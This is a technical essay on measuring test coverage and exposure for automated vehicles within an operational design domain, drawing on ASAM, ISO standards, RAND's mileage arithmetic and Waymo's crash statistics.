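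ASAM leaves the choice of metric to the user. Its concept paper for OpenODD put metrics in an optional extension to the core language, and its summary of the finished OpenODD 1.0.0 describes taxonomies, rules and exchange formats but does not mention coverage. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, writes that OpenODD permits metrics for test coverage. That description fits the concept paper better than the published standard, especially since Rabe also calls the language XML-based and ASAM's summary does not mention XML. ASAM's scenario language has its own coverage functions, described in *7.5 Coverage*. Users can record values during a test, combine them in "cross coverage" and grade the result with a formula they write themselves.

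### Counting bins, or giving each test a width

ASAM's concept paper proposes two methods. The first divides every continuous attribute into ranges within which the tester expects similar behaviour, and forms a bin from each combination of ranges. A program monitors each test, counts how often it enters each bin, and reports the share of bins with at least a minimum number of occurrences, such as ten. A long drive past several junctions can therefore add to several bins. But ten occurrences on one drive, with the same weather and sensors, are weaker evidence than ten separate tests.

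The second method starts from the observation that a test follows a single line through the space of possible conditions and so fills none of its volume. ASAM therefore gives each test a width, a range of neighbouring values that it is taken to represent. A test at 50 km/h might stand for all speeds from 40 to 60. The tests together then cover a region S, and ASAM compares it with the ODD, O, by intersection over union:

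IoU = |S ∩ O| / |S ∪ O|.

The vertical bars stand for the size of a region. This formula lowers the score when tests extend beyond the ODD. Suppose a shuttle's ODD allows speeds up to 40 km/h, and its tests cover that whole range plus speeds from 40 to 50 km/h, to check how the shuttle responds outside its ODD. The intersection is 40 km/h wide and the union is 50, so the score is 80%. Without the extra tests, it would be 100%. ISO asks for tests outside the boundary, so a better measure of coverage is |S ∩ O| / |O|, with a separate figure for tests outside the ODD.

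The number of tests needed depends largely on the chosen width, which is the share of an attribute's range that one test represents. If each test represents half the range, two tests can cover one attribute. With six such attributes, each test represents (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 of the space, so the developer needs at least 64 tests. If each test represents a fifth of each range, the minimum rises to 15,625. Width has no obvious meaning for categories, because a category such as a T-junction has no neighbouring values. A developer with both kinds of attribute will probably count categories in bins and use widths, if at all, for quantities.

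### Six attributes and several kinds of 100%

Suppose the developer of a shuttle describes its ODD with six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Radial road, distributor road, minor road, parking, shared space | 5 |
| Junction | None, T-junction, Y-junction, crossroads, mini-roundabout | 5 |
| Rainfall | None; above 0 and under 2.5 mm/h; 2.5 to under 7.6; 7.6 to 10 | 4 |
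| Light | Day, low ambient light, night | 3 |
| Other road user | None, pedestrian, cyclist, car, bus, animal | 6 |
| Shuttle's speed | Up to 10 km/h, over 10 to 20, over 20 to 30, over 30 to 40 | 4 |

This applies the classification tree method, which car makers use widely. The developer divides each input into classes, then builds each test by choosing one class from each input. The developer also has to decide how thoroughly to combine the classes.

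| What the tests must reach | Number of items | Fewest tests | Share of all bins those tests reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 27 | 6 | 0.08% |
| Every pair of values | 301 | At least 30 | 0.4% with 30 tests |
| Every triple of values | 1,773 | At least 150 | 2% with 150 tests |
| Every combination | 7,200 | 7,200 | 100% |
| Every combination ten times | 7,200 | 72,000 | 100% |

A developer who meets any of these targets can truthfully report "100% coverage". The last figure assumes that each test stays in one bin. At five minutes each, 72,000 tests would take 6,000 hours, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a test track.

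Six tests are enough for the first row because the longest list has six values, and each test can use a new value from every list until that list runs out. The heaviest rain might then occur only once, by day, on an empty road. Covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because six kinds of road user and five types of road make 30 combinations, and a test can contain only one of them. A program chooses values for the other four attributes so that every remaining pair also appears in some test, which may take a few more tests.

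Choosing tests in this way is called combinatorial testing. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have promoted it for software because nearly every failure in the records they studied involved only a few factors. If two factors are enough to cause a failure, a set of tests that contains every pair will produce that combination at least once, which is a large gain for 30 tests. But the records came from conventional software, and a driving system that relies on neural networks may fail because of more factors, or factors that nobody wrote down.

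Tests that cover every pair of attribute values can still miss failures that occur only when three particular values combine. Light, rainfall and road user have 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 combinations, so 30 tests leave at least 42 untried. One of these may be a cyclist at night in the heaviest rain.

The coverage denominator should include only bins that are inside the ODD and physically possible. If the ODD excludes shared spaces in rain, 1,080 of the 7,200 bins are outside it, and a developer who leaves them in the denominator can reach only 85% coverage without testing outside the ODD. Other bins may be physically impossible. Rabe rules these out with logical constraints, for example because a car cannot cross the shuttle's path where there is no crossing. De Gelder and colleagues note that another vehicle is far less likely to cut in on a single-lane road. The developer should list any bins removed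 as impossible, because removing an inconvenient bin also raises the score.

The table also allows only one kind of road user at a time, although real streets have pedestrians and cyclists together. If each of the five kinds can be present or absent, the attribute has 2⁵ = 32 values instead of six, and the number of bins grows from 7,200 to 38,400. The first developer's "every combination" left out most of these bins, and the percentage did not reflect the omission.

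None of these percentages depends on whether the shuttle passed the tests. A test in which it hits a cyclist covers its bin as fully as one in which it stops, so a coverage figure should be reported with the test results.

### What published figures measure

Researchers often publish figures on something narrower than tests of a vehicle against its ODD. De Gelder and colleagues measured recordings of traffic, because developers commonly base test scenarios on such data. Tests built from recordings that lack a condition are likely to lack it too.

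They sort recorded scenarios into categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attach tags for particular features, such as a vehicle in the left lane. With L for the set of tags, C for the set of categories and N(l, c) for the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, their first metric is

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n|L||C|)) × Σ min(n, N(l, c)),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. The developer chooses n, the number of examples wanted in each cell. The minimum in the formula prevents a thousand examples in a common cell from making up for an empty one.

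Unlike ASAM's first method, this formula gives partial credit to cells that fall short of the target. Suppose the target is ten examples per cell, and half the cells have ten while the rest have nine. ASAM's method gives 50%, because only half the cells reach the target. De Gelder and colleagues' formula gives 95%. ASAM's figure is better for checking whether a developer has met a commitment, while the formula's figure changes more smoothly as data come in.

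They applied the metric to HighD, a set of drone recordings that covers more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the one under study, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and checked them for 18 tags, which gives 180 cells, one for each pairing of category and tag. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. The cell with the fewest scenarios had 12, in which the vehicle under study changed lanes ahead of another while a nearby vehicle moved to the right. With n = 100, nine cells fall short, and the published counts give a coverage of about 97%, or 95% by ASAM's method.

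These are good results for a large dataset, but they apply only to what the tags record, which is whether vehicles are cars or lorries, where they are, how fast they go compared with the vehicle under study and what they do. No tag concerns rain, light or the road surface. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking tags from the ODD description, and expect a real application to need many more tags and categories. The metric also checks each tag separately within a category, so it does not show whether a lorry and a vehicle alongside, each common in cut-ins, ever occur in the same one.

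Other researchers use "coverage" for a judgement instead of a count. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods that generate test scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score". Reviewers grade each method from 0.10 to 1.00 in six areas, and the score is 100 times the average, so the lowest possible score is 10. Three of the areas are road types, the presence of vulnerable road users and the variety of regional traffic rules. A fourth is how much control a user has over the scenarios, which is useful but has little to do with how much of an ODD the scenarios reach. Weather and light have no area of their own. The score may help a reader compare methods, but a developer could not use it in a safety case as the share of an ODD that tests had reached.

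*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for choosing tests in simulators that generate the traffic scene interactively, goes back to counting. It describes each test by its ODD conditions, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the behaviour, the kind of failure and whether the test is valid evidence. The overall score combines coverage of single values with coverage of pairs:

Coverage = α × (weighted average for single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

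The weight α is between 0 and 1. *WM-Cov* includes pairs because driving failures often arise from the combination of a context and a behaviour. This is sound, but averaging the two figures hides the weaker one. With α = 0.5, tests that reach every value but only 40% of the pairs score 70%, the same as tests that reach 70% of each. Reporting the figures separately would be more informative. Kinds of failure are also an odd coverage target, since a vehicle that never fails in one of the listed ways cannot fill that bin. That part of the score reflects how well the tests find faults more than how much of the ODD they reach.

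### From coverage to safety

To conclude that the shuttle is safe in its ODD because it passed tests that covered the ODD, a developer needs at least four further premises. The list of attributes must contain those that affect safety. The system must behave the same way throughout each bin. The tests must vary what other road users do as well as the conditions in which they do it. And each test must be valid, so that a shuttle that passes it would also handle the tested situation safely on the road.

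No taxonomy is complete, so a developer can never fully establish the first premise. A more common mistake is to leave out an attribute that the taxonomy contains. The shuttle's six attributes include rainfall but not road surface condition, so all 72,000 tests could take place on roads without ice or standing water. A reviewer can catch this by going through the taxonomy and asking the developer to justify each omission.

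### Whether the system behaves alike within a bin

A bin is useful only because one test in it is supposed to indicate how the system behaves in the rest of the bin. If the system behaved identically throughout a bin, one test would be enough. ASAM's example of a minimum of ten occurrences therefore makes sense only if the behavior might vary within the bin, and ten tests reduce that doubt only a little.

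Suppose the shuttle fails in a share p of the conditions within one bin, and the developer tests it in ten of those conditions, picked independently at random. The shuttle passes all ten tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 35% if p is 10%. Ten passes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes 299 passes in a row per bin, or over two million tests across 7,200 bins.

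Few developers would demand this of every bin, because results in neighbouring bins are also evidence. A shuttle that drives well in light rain and in the heaviest permitted rain probably drives well in between. This inference is reasonable for physical effects that change gradually, but it repeats the premise on a larger scale by assuming that performance does not change abruptly from one bin to the next.

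Even gradual changes can be large within a range. In ASAM's example, a test at 50 km/h represents speeds from 40 to 60, which is doubtful for any test that involves braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration a vehicle needs 44% more distance to stop from 60 km/h than from 50. A vehicle that stops just short of a pedestrian when braking from 50 would hit the pedestrian when braking from 60, even though 60 counts as covered under this method. A test at the top of the range would represent it better.

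Perception is harder because nobody knows in advance where the abrupt changes are. Two cyclists on a minor road, at night, in light rain and at the same speed are in the same bin even if one wears a reflective jacket and the other a black coat. As Ryan and McDermid argue, the conditions in which a neural network works need not follow categories that people find natural. Finer ranges help only if they divide the attribute that matters. Splitting every value of all six attributes in two would multiply the number of bins to test by 64, to 460,800, and still leave the two cyclists in the same bin.

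To check the premise, a developer can test the edges of a range, which are more likely to expose a change than the middle, and random points, which can expose changes nobody expected. If results within a bin differ, the developer should split it. Recording a margin is more informative than recording only a pass. ASAM's scenario language, for example, can store the time to collision at the end of a lane change. Suppose a shuttle must keep 1 m from cyclists and keeps 1.8 m in rain of 3 mm/h, 1.6 m at 5 mm/h and 1.1 m at 7 mm/h. It has passed three times in one bin, but the trend suggests it may fail before the top of the range.

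The premise that a system behaves uniformly within a bin is the weakest of the four, at least for systems with learned perception. A developer can check the list of attributes against a standard and can watch a recording to see what a cyclist did, but cannot check uniform behaviour directly, because the premise also covers all the tests that nobody ran.

### What other road users do

The 7,200 bins could all contain only cyclists who ride straight at a steady speed. If the developer also divides each bin by eight kinds of behaviour, such as braking, swerving or turning without a signal, the number rises to 57,600.

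Under ISO 34503, the tester chooses behaviours from a library that may include undesirable ones, so the library needs the same scrutiny as the taxonomy. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes scenario coverage, which concerns events such as another vehicle changing lanes, from situation coverage, which concerns the circumstances outside and inside the vehicle. Its third measure, requirements coverage, is whether the tests have checked the system against its acceptance criteria. A developer can complete one of these and neglect the others. For example, testers might put a shuttle through every listed situation but check only for collisions, not whether it gives way.

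Behaviour is continuous too, so testers usually work with "logical scenarios", which give ranges instead of fixed values. For example, a car might cut in 10 to 30 m ahead of the shuttle, travelling 0 to 20 km/h slower. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an approach that divides the continuous test space into logical scenarios and explores each in simulation, on proving grounds and on the road. This makes the space manageable, but the results apply only to the scenarios someone has listed.

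Recorded traffic offers an independent check on such a list. De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the moments in the motorway data belonged to at least one of their 10 categories. In the rest, either no surrounding vehicle matched any of the descriptions or there was no other vehicle. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study), would have raised the figure to 100%. This might be sensible, since driving with nobody ahead is a real situation. But they warn that broad categories can also fill the gap without capturing anything important. For example, "driving on motorway" would cover every moment in the data by itself.

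They therefore also counted how many nearby vehicles had a main role in at least one scenario. All vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane did. Some vehicles farther ahead did not, partly because the second vehicle ahead in a traffic jam can be close without belonging to any category. The share fell substantially when they included neighbouring lanes, and fell again when they included vehicles behind. Two of the categories concern overtaking, which accounts for some vehicles alongside, but only one involves a vehicle that may stay behind throughout. The motorway categories look much less complete by this measure than by the tag metric, which gave 100%.

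Adding categories for rare behaviour lets the list cover more of the recorded traffic, but it also creates cells with few examples, so tag coverage falls. A developer who reports only one of the two checks can therefore improve that result while making the other worse. Neither check detects behaviour that is absent from the recordings, and 40,000 km of motorway driving will contain few people walking on the carriageway.

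### Whether a test is valid

A test can count toward a coverage bin even if the encounter it was designed to test never happens. For example, a simulated cyclist may be meant to reach a junction just as the shuttle pulls out, but the shuttle starts early and is gone before the cyclist arrives. A program that checks only the conditions will still count the test as covering a cyclist at a T-junction in light rain, and the shuttle will pass the test. ISO 34505 requires a comparison of the executed test with the specified one, which should reveal the mismatch, but the coverage count will still be wrong unless the developer also removes the failed attempt from it.

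Simulation can also make coverage look better than it is. Simulated rain may darken the picture without putting drops on the lens or spray behind lorries, so a camera system that passes in the simulator may fail on a wet road. The developer would then have counted the rain bins as covered without testing the system against these effects. Repeating a sample of the simulated tests on a track, and comparing what the sensors detected as well as whether the vehicle passed, gives direct evidence of how well the simulator matches real conditions. The sample should include the most difficult bins, because agreement on dry roads by day is little reason to trust the simulator for rain at night.

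De Gelder and colleagues point out that software that finds scenarios in recordings may raise the data's coverage by reporting events that never happened and lower it by missing real ones. A developer can estimate both errors by having people check a random sample of the labels. Rare bins need a larger share of that sample, because in a bin with 12 scenarios a few false detections can make up much of the evidence.

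## What can be said about how often conditions occur

Coverage gives equal weight to a bin that a shuttle encounters on every trip and one that it encounters once in ten years. To estimate how often the shuttle will fail in service, its developer also needs the exposure of each bin, which is the share of operating time, distance or trips in which its conditions occur. Tests cannot supply this figure. Passing a thousand tests in simulated rain doesn't show how often it rains where the shuttle will run.

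### Exposure classes

Car makers mostly use "exposure" in the sense of ISO 26262, their standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes a definition under which a vehicle is exposed while it is in a situation that would become dangerous if a particular fault occurred. For example, a loss of braking power does little harm in a parking space but may be fatal on a steep descent, so engineers ask how much of its time a car spends going downhill. The third part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers this analysis and divides exposure into five classes. ISO lists the document as due for revision.

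| Class | Probability of the situation | Share of average operating time |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | No figure |
| E1 | Very low | No figure |
| E2 | Low | Under 1% |
| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% |
| E4 | High | Over 10% |

Kemmann, in a thesis on hazard analysis, treats each step from one class to the next as roughly a factor of ten. Engineers combine the class with ratings of how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. Together these give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. For a fault that could cause fatal harm that people could not avoid, E2 leads to ASIL B, E3 to C and E4 to D. A situation that rises from 0.9% to 1.1% of operating time moves from E2 to E3, which can add a good deal of development work.

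The share of driving time that a condition takes up is a better measure for rain, which lasts, than for a brief event such as a car cutting in. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) accepts either a share of driving time or a rate, such as once an hour, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses the expected number of encounters per hour. Either measure works if the developer pairs it with a matching failure rate, such as failures per hour of rain for a share of time or failures per cut-in for an hourly rate.

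ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, uses "exposure" in two senses. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out that one note describes exposure as the probability of encountering triggering conditions, while the figures apply it to scenarios in which the hazard can lead to harm. Low sun that blinds a camera is a triggering condition, whereas a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle is part of the scenario. The two occur at different frequencies, so a developer who reports "the exposure" should state which one is meant.

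### Where the frequencies come from

A taxonomy lists the conditions to count but not how often they occur. PAS 1883 has entries for both night and volcanic ash, and Khastgir adds that all attributes have equal importance. That is sensible for a vocabulary, since rare conditions need names as much as common ones do. An ODD doesn't include frequencies either. An ODD that allows rain up to 10 mm/h is the same in Bergen and Seville, although the vehicle would spend far more time in rain in Bergen. Frequencies belong to the target operational domain (TOD) and have to come from data about where the system will run.

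According to ASAM, OpenODD allows users to quantify exposure, but in the concept paper the numbers come from outside the language. ASAM tells users to retrieve statistics for the target country, or count conditions in labelled test drives, and divide by the total.

| Source | What it counts | What the developer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather records | Hours of rain, snow or fog at a station | How much driving takes place in those hours |
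| Traffic statistics | Distance people drive on each type of road | Whether the automated fleet will use the same roads |
| Fleet recordings | Conditions and events met while driving | Whether the fleet drove in the same places, seasons and hours |
| Expert catalogues | An agreed class for each situation | Whether the situation is as common in this TOD |

Even a simple conversion from records to exposure can go wrong. In one of ASAM's examples, a program looks up how often it snowed in Germany in 2020, for a vehicle that can handle any weather except snow. The program subtracts the share of snow from one and labels the result the percentage of unsuitable weather. If it snowed 3% of the time, the program would output 97% instead of 3%.

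A subtler mistake is to measure how often a condition occurs over all hours instead of operating hours. Over a year, roughly half of all hours are dark. A shuttle that runs from six in the morning until midnight misses most of the darkness before dawn, so only about a third of its operating hours are dark. If passengers order more rides when it rains, a robotaxi fleet will also spend a larger share of its operating time in rain than the share of rainy hours in weather-station records.

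Manufacturers can avoid some of this work by using a shared catalogue. The German car industry's association publishes one (VDA, 2023), in which experts use various data sources to assign E classes to situations by duration and by frequency. It focuses on ordinary cars and explicitly excludes taxis, so a robotaxi developer would need to check each class before using it.

Guessing the exposure class from the attributes does not work well. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a simple baseline rule that assigns E4 to urban roads and highways and E3 to parking, then lowers the class by one step in bad weather or poor visibility. Rules of this kind predicted severity and controllability fairly well but exposure poorly.

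Fleet recordings are the most direct source. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, argue that fixed cameras cannot represent road traffic as a whole, and that only customers' cars can collect the data ISO 21448 calls for. Two of the three work for Mercedes-Benz, which has such a fleet. They acknowledge that sensors, storage, bandwidth and restrictions on the use of personal data limit what a car can send back.

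Another weakness of recordings of human drivers is that the frequencies may not carry over to automated vehicles, which may drive differently (*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, 2021). For example, a cautious vehicle that leaves a long gap ahead encourages other drivers to cut in. How often they do so depends partly on the vehicle's own software, so the developer can measure it properly only once the vehicle is on the road.

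### Night, rain and motorways together

Suppose a developer finds that a vehicle spends 30% of its operating time in the dark, 8% in rain and 40% on motorways. (The figures are invented.) The developer now needs the exposure to all three at once. Multiplying gives

0.30 × 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.0096,

or 0.96%, just below the boundary between E2 and E3. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes a rule in ISO 26262 that engineers should choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. An estimate this close to 1% is surely doubtful, so E3 is the better choice even if the multiplication is correct.

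The multiplication is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If they are not, all the rain might fall while the vehicle is on a motorway at night, and the combined share would be 8%. It might also never rain at such times, and the share would be zero. For three shares a, b and c, the combined share can lie anywhere between

max(0, a + b + c − 2) and min(a, b, c).

With these figures, that range is 0% to 8%. To find the true value, the developer needs conditional shares:

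P(night, rain, motorway) = P(night) × P(rain | night) × P(motorway | night and rain),

where the vertical bar means "given". The same three totals are compatible with all of these cases:

| Relationship | Calculation | Combined share | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% × 8% × 40% | 0.96% | E2 |
| More rain at night, and more motorway driving in it | 30% × 12% × 50% | 1.8% | E3 |
| Little motorway driving on rainy nights | 30% × 8% × 15% | 0.36% | E2 |
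| All rain falls on motorway drives at night | 8% | 8% | E3 |

ASAM warns that exposures to single attributes are not generally independent. Its concept paper explains how to calculate each exposure separately, but the entry for combinations proposes a table of values or a probability distribution and then reads "n/a for now". This gap is serious because hazards often depend on combinations, and it is also hard to fill. The shuttle with 7,200 bins has six attributes with 27 values in total, so a developer needs only 21 separate shares when assuming independence, but 7,199 otherwise.

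Kemmann reduces the work by asking experts only about pairs of factors. If one factor implies another, as driving implies a speed above zero, adding the second leaves the exposure class unchanged. Two factors can also exclude each other, such as ice on the road and an air temperature of 50 °C. One factor can also make another less likely by a stated number of classes. Stop-and-go traffic on a mountain pass, for example, might be two classes rarer than the mountain pass alone. Kemmann considered Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent dependent probabilities, but rejected them because they do not allow circular influences between factors.

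Checking pairs of conditions for dependence is a reasonable compromise when the alternative is to assume that all conditions are independent, but the result depends on which pairs the experts examine. In Kemmann's table, natural conditions have no significant influence on where a car drives or on which other road users are present. That looks wrong, because fewer people cycle in heavy rain and some drivers avoid mountain roads in snow.

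As Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, if developers use exposure to argue that a risk is low, ISO 21448 explicitly requires them to consider whether the triggering condition and the scenario tend to occur together. Low sun and children crossing the road are both fairly rare over a whole day, but they coincide on a winter morning outside a school, so multiplying the two daily averages would underestimate the risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues call the representation of such joint distributions an open research question.

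Dividing situations too finely can also artificially lower their exposure class. A situation that makes up 4% of operating time belongs in E3. If an engineer splits it into eight equal parts, by rain intensity and lane width for example, each part makes up 0.5% and falls in E2, though the car is no safer. Kemmann cites the ISO 26262 rule that forbids a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL. An ODD taxonomy with many leaves makes this mistake easy, so engineers should add up the shares of all situations in which the same fault would have the same effect.

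### Exposure, failure rates and total risk

With a share for every bin, a developer can combine test results into one figure. Let e_b be the exposure of bin b, and p_b the share of driving in that bin in which the shuttle fails. The overall failure rate is

R = Σ e_b × p_b,

where the sum runs over all bins. Take five minutes of driving as the unit, and suppose that ordinary conditions make up 99% of the shuttle's driving. There it fails in 1 of every 100,000 five-minute periods. In the other 1%, which is rain at night, it fails in 1 of every 100. Then

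R = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or 11 in 100,000. Rain at night is responsible for about 90% of the failures.

A developer with time for 1,000 tests can divide them evenly between the two bins or in proportion to real driving. An even split puts 500 tests in rain at night, and about five of them should fail. A proportional split puts only ten tests there, and there is a 90% chance that all ten pass. The even split is therefore much better at finding the weakness, but its overall failure rate, five in 1,000 or 0.5%, is about 45 times the rate on the road. To estimate R from the even tests, the developer has to weight each bin's failure rate by its exposure, which requires the joint shares that are so hard to obtain.

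Tests in proportion to real driving give R without those shares, because common conditions automatically come up often. If n independent tests all pass, the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, which for large n is close to 3/n. If 72,000 tests drawn at random from real operating conditions all pass, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 4 in 100,000. One failure among them would raise it to about 7 in 100,000.

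The same number of tests, spread over 7,200 bins with ten in each, does not support such a figure for the road. If one bin makes up 5% of real driving, ten passes in that bin are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. That rate alone would add 1.3 percentage points to R, about 300 times the bound from random tests. Evidence from neighbouring bins could narrow this range a great deal.

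Random tests can also miss rare conditions. A bound of 4 in 100,000 allows the shuttle to fail every time in conditions that make up 1 in 100,000 of its driving, and there is about an even chance that none of the 72,000 tests included those conditions. The bound also allows one failure every 2,000 hours, or about one every four months for a single shuttle that runs 18 hours a day.

The bound also depends on several assumptions. The tests have to be a random sample of the conditions in the TOD, including their combinations, so a test programme cannot wait for good weather. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that hazardous events may be more frequent in some parts of the design domain than in others, and that some parts are harder to test, so tests tend to accumulate in the easy parts. The tests also have to be independent, which excludes treating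 twelve consecutive periods from one drive as twelve tests. The software has to stay the same during testing and afterwards in service, and the testers have to recognise every failure.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* sets a tolerable rate for each type of scenario at each level of severity. These rates add up across types, so each one has to shrink as the list of scenarios grows. If a hundred types each fall just below the same limit, their total is nearly a hundred times that limit.

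### RAND's calculation

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred vehicles travelling day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting vehicles on the road.

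RAND's figures assumed test fleets, but commercial services have since driven comparable distances. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is about equal to the smaller of RAND's two distances. This doesn't mean its vehicles have passed RAND's test, which requires that nobody die in those miles and that the system remain unchanged. Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, and its software has changed repeatedly. RAND's death rate also covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways.

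The same arithmetic limits claims about exposure. ASAM's concept paper proposes a way to allow freeways in an ODD although pedestrians occasionally walk on them. The developer attaches a qualifier, P8, to the exclusion of pedestrians, and the freeway counts as inside the ODD if pedestrians appear less than once in 10⁸ hours. To establish that rate from driving records alone, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million hours without seeing a pedestrian. Waymo's whole history comes to about 14 million hours at an average of 20 mph. Evidence for the rate would have to come from police records, roadside cameras, or an argument that fences keep pedestrians off the freeway.

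### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

An operator with a fleet in service can measure R directly, without knowing its terms. Waymo counts crashes per million miles and compares the result with human driving in the same cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96%, and also reports 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The team's earlier study, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

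Waymo has since applied similar methods to more miles and publishes the results on a web page that it updates regularly. The updates are not peer-reviewed. The figures below cover crashes through June 2026 in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
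| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, this is a reduction of 82%. The benchmarks come from police records and traffic counts, which Waymo limits to passenger vehicles on the types of road its own vehicles use, excluding freeways. It then reweights each city's benchmark towards the districts where its vehicles drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% nationally that go unreported to the police. This last adjustment raises the benchmark by nearly half, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

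The adjustment for place matters more, as the benchmarks in the table suggest. If Waymo had driven 40 million of its San Francisco miles in Phoenix instead, with the same crash rates in each city, the combined benchmark would have been 3.07 and the overall reduction 79%. Because the total can change without any change in how safely anyone drives, the comparison within each city is more informative. Quartz (2026) overstates the match when it describes the human drivers as travelling identical routes in the same period. Reweighting by district does not reproduce individual routes. It also does not adjust for time of day, so a difference would remain if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars on the same streets.

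The two groups' data may also cover different periods. Waymo (2026) states that its comparison covers the same period for both, but a data file listed in Waymo's (2025) release notes pairs miles from September 2020 to June 2025 with a benchmark labelled 2022. Waymo may have changed this since. A difference of a few years could slightly change the 82% reduction but is unlikely to account for it.

Serious injuries are much rarer, so the figures are less certain. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the benchmark is treated as exact, a count of three is compatible with a reduction anywhere from 85% to 99%. In Atlanta, the reduction is 100%, but the benchmark predicts only about two such crashes in 8.6 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers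 would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in the update at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. Three crashes at each of those distances would produce the same percentages, so the rise need not mean that the vehicles improved. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the police report by publication, so the data for the most recent months may be missing some serious crashes.

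Other evidence supports this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the benchmark. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the result does not depend on including old cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. It finds that crashes at intersections make up a smaller share of the total, as expected if they have fallen more than crashes in general. This method covers every company that reports to the US regulator, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

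Quartz also reports analysts' criticism that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. This is true of the data behind the comparison, but Waymo still has good evidence of fewer injury crashes on surface streets in five places, under the conditions in which it chose to operate. The benchmarks exclude freeways, so they provide no evidence about the freeway construction zones that led to its recalls. A single rate also doesn't show which conditions produce the remaining crashes, though Waymo's figures by crash type help a little. Rear-end collisions with injuries are down by only 48% and account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

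### A new city, season or software release

Moving to a new city changes the exposures in the formula for R and may add bins in which the fleet has hardly driven. Waymo's five areas get little snow, so its 271 million miles are of little use for predicting how its vehicles would do in a Boston winter.

Jang takes the position of an insurer who has to set a price before a service opens. The usual method averages a city's own record with the record of all cities, giving the city's own more weight as its miles accumulate. Applied to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities, Jang's model gives each city's own record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of every estimate still comes from elsewhere. Jang therefore tries to rely most on data from the most similar cities, judged by features such as road layout, intersections and the number of pedestrians. Downtown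 Phoenix, for example, may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. The idea is sensible but unproven, since Jang calculates that its advantage would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

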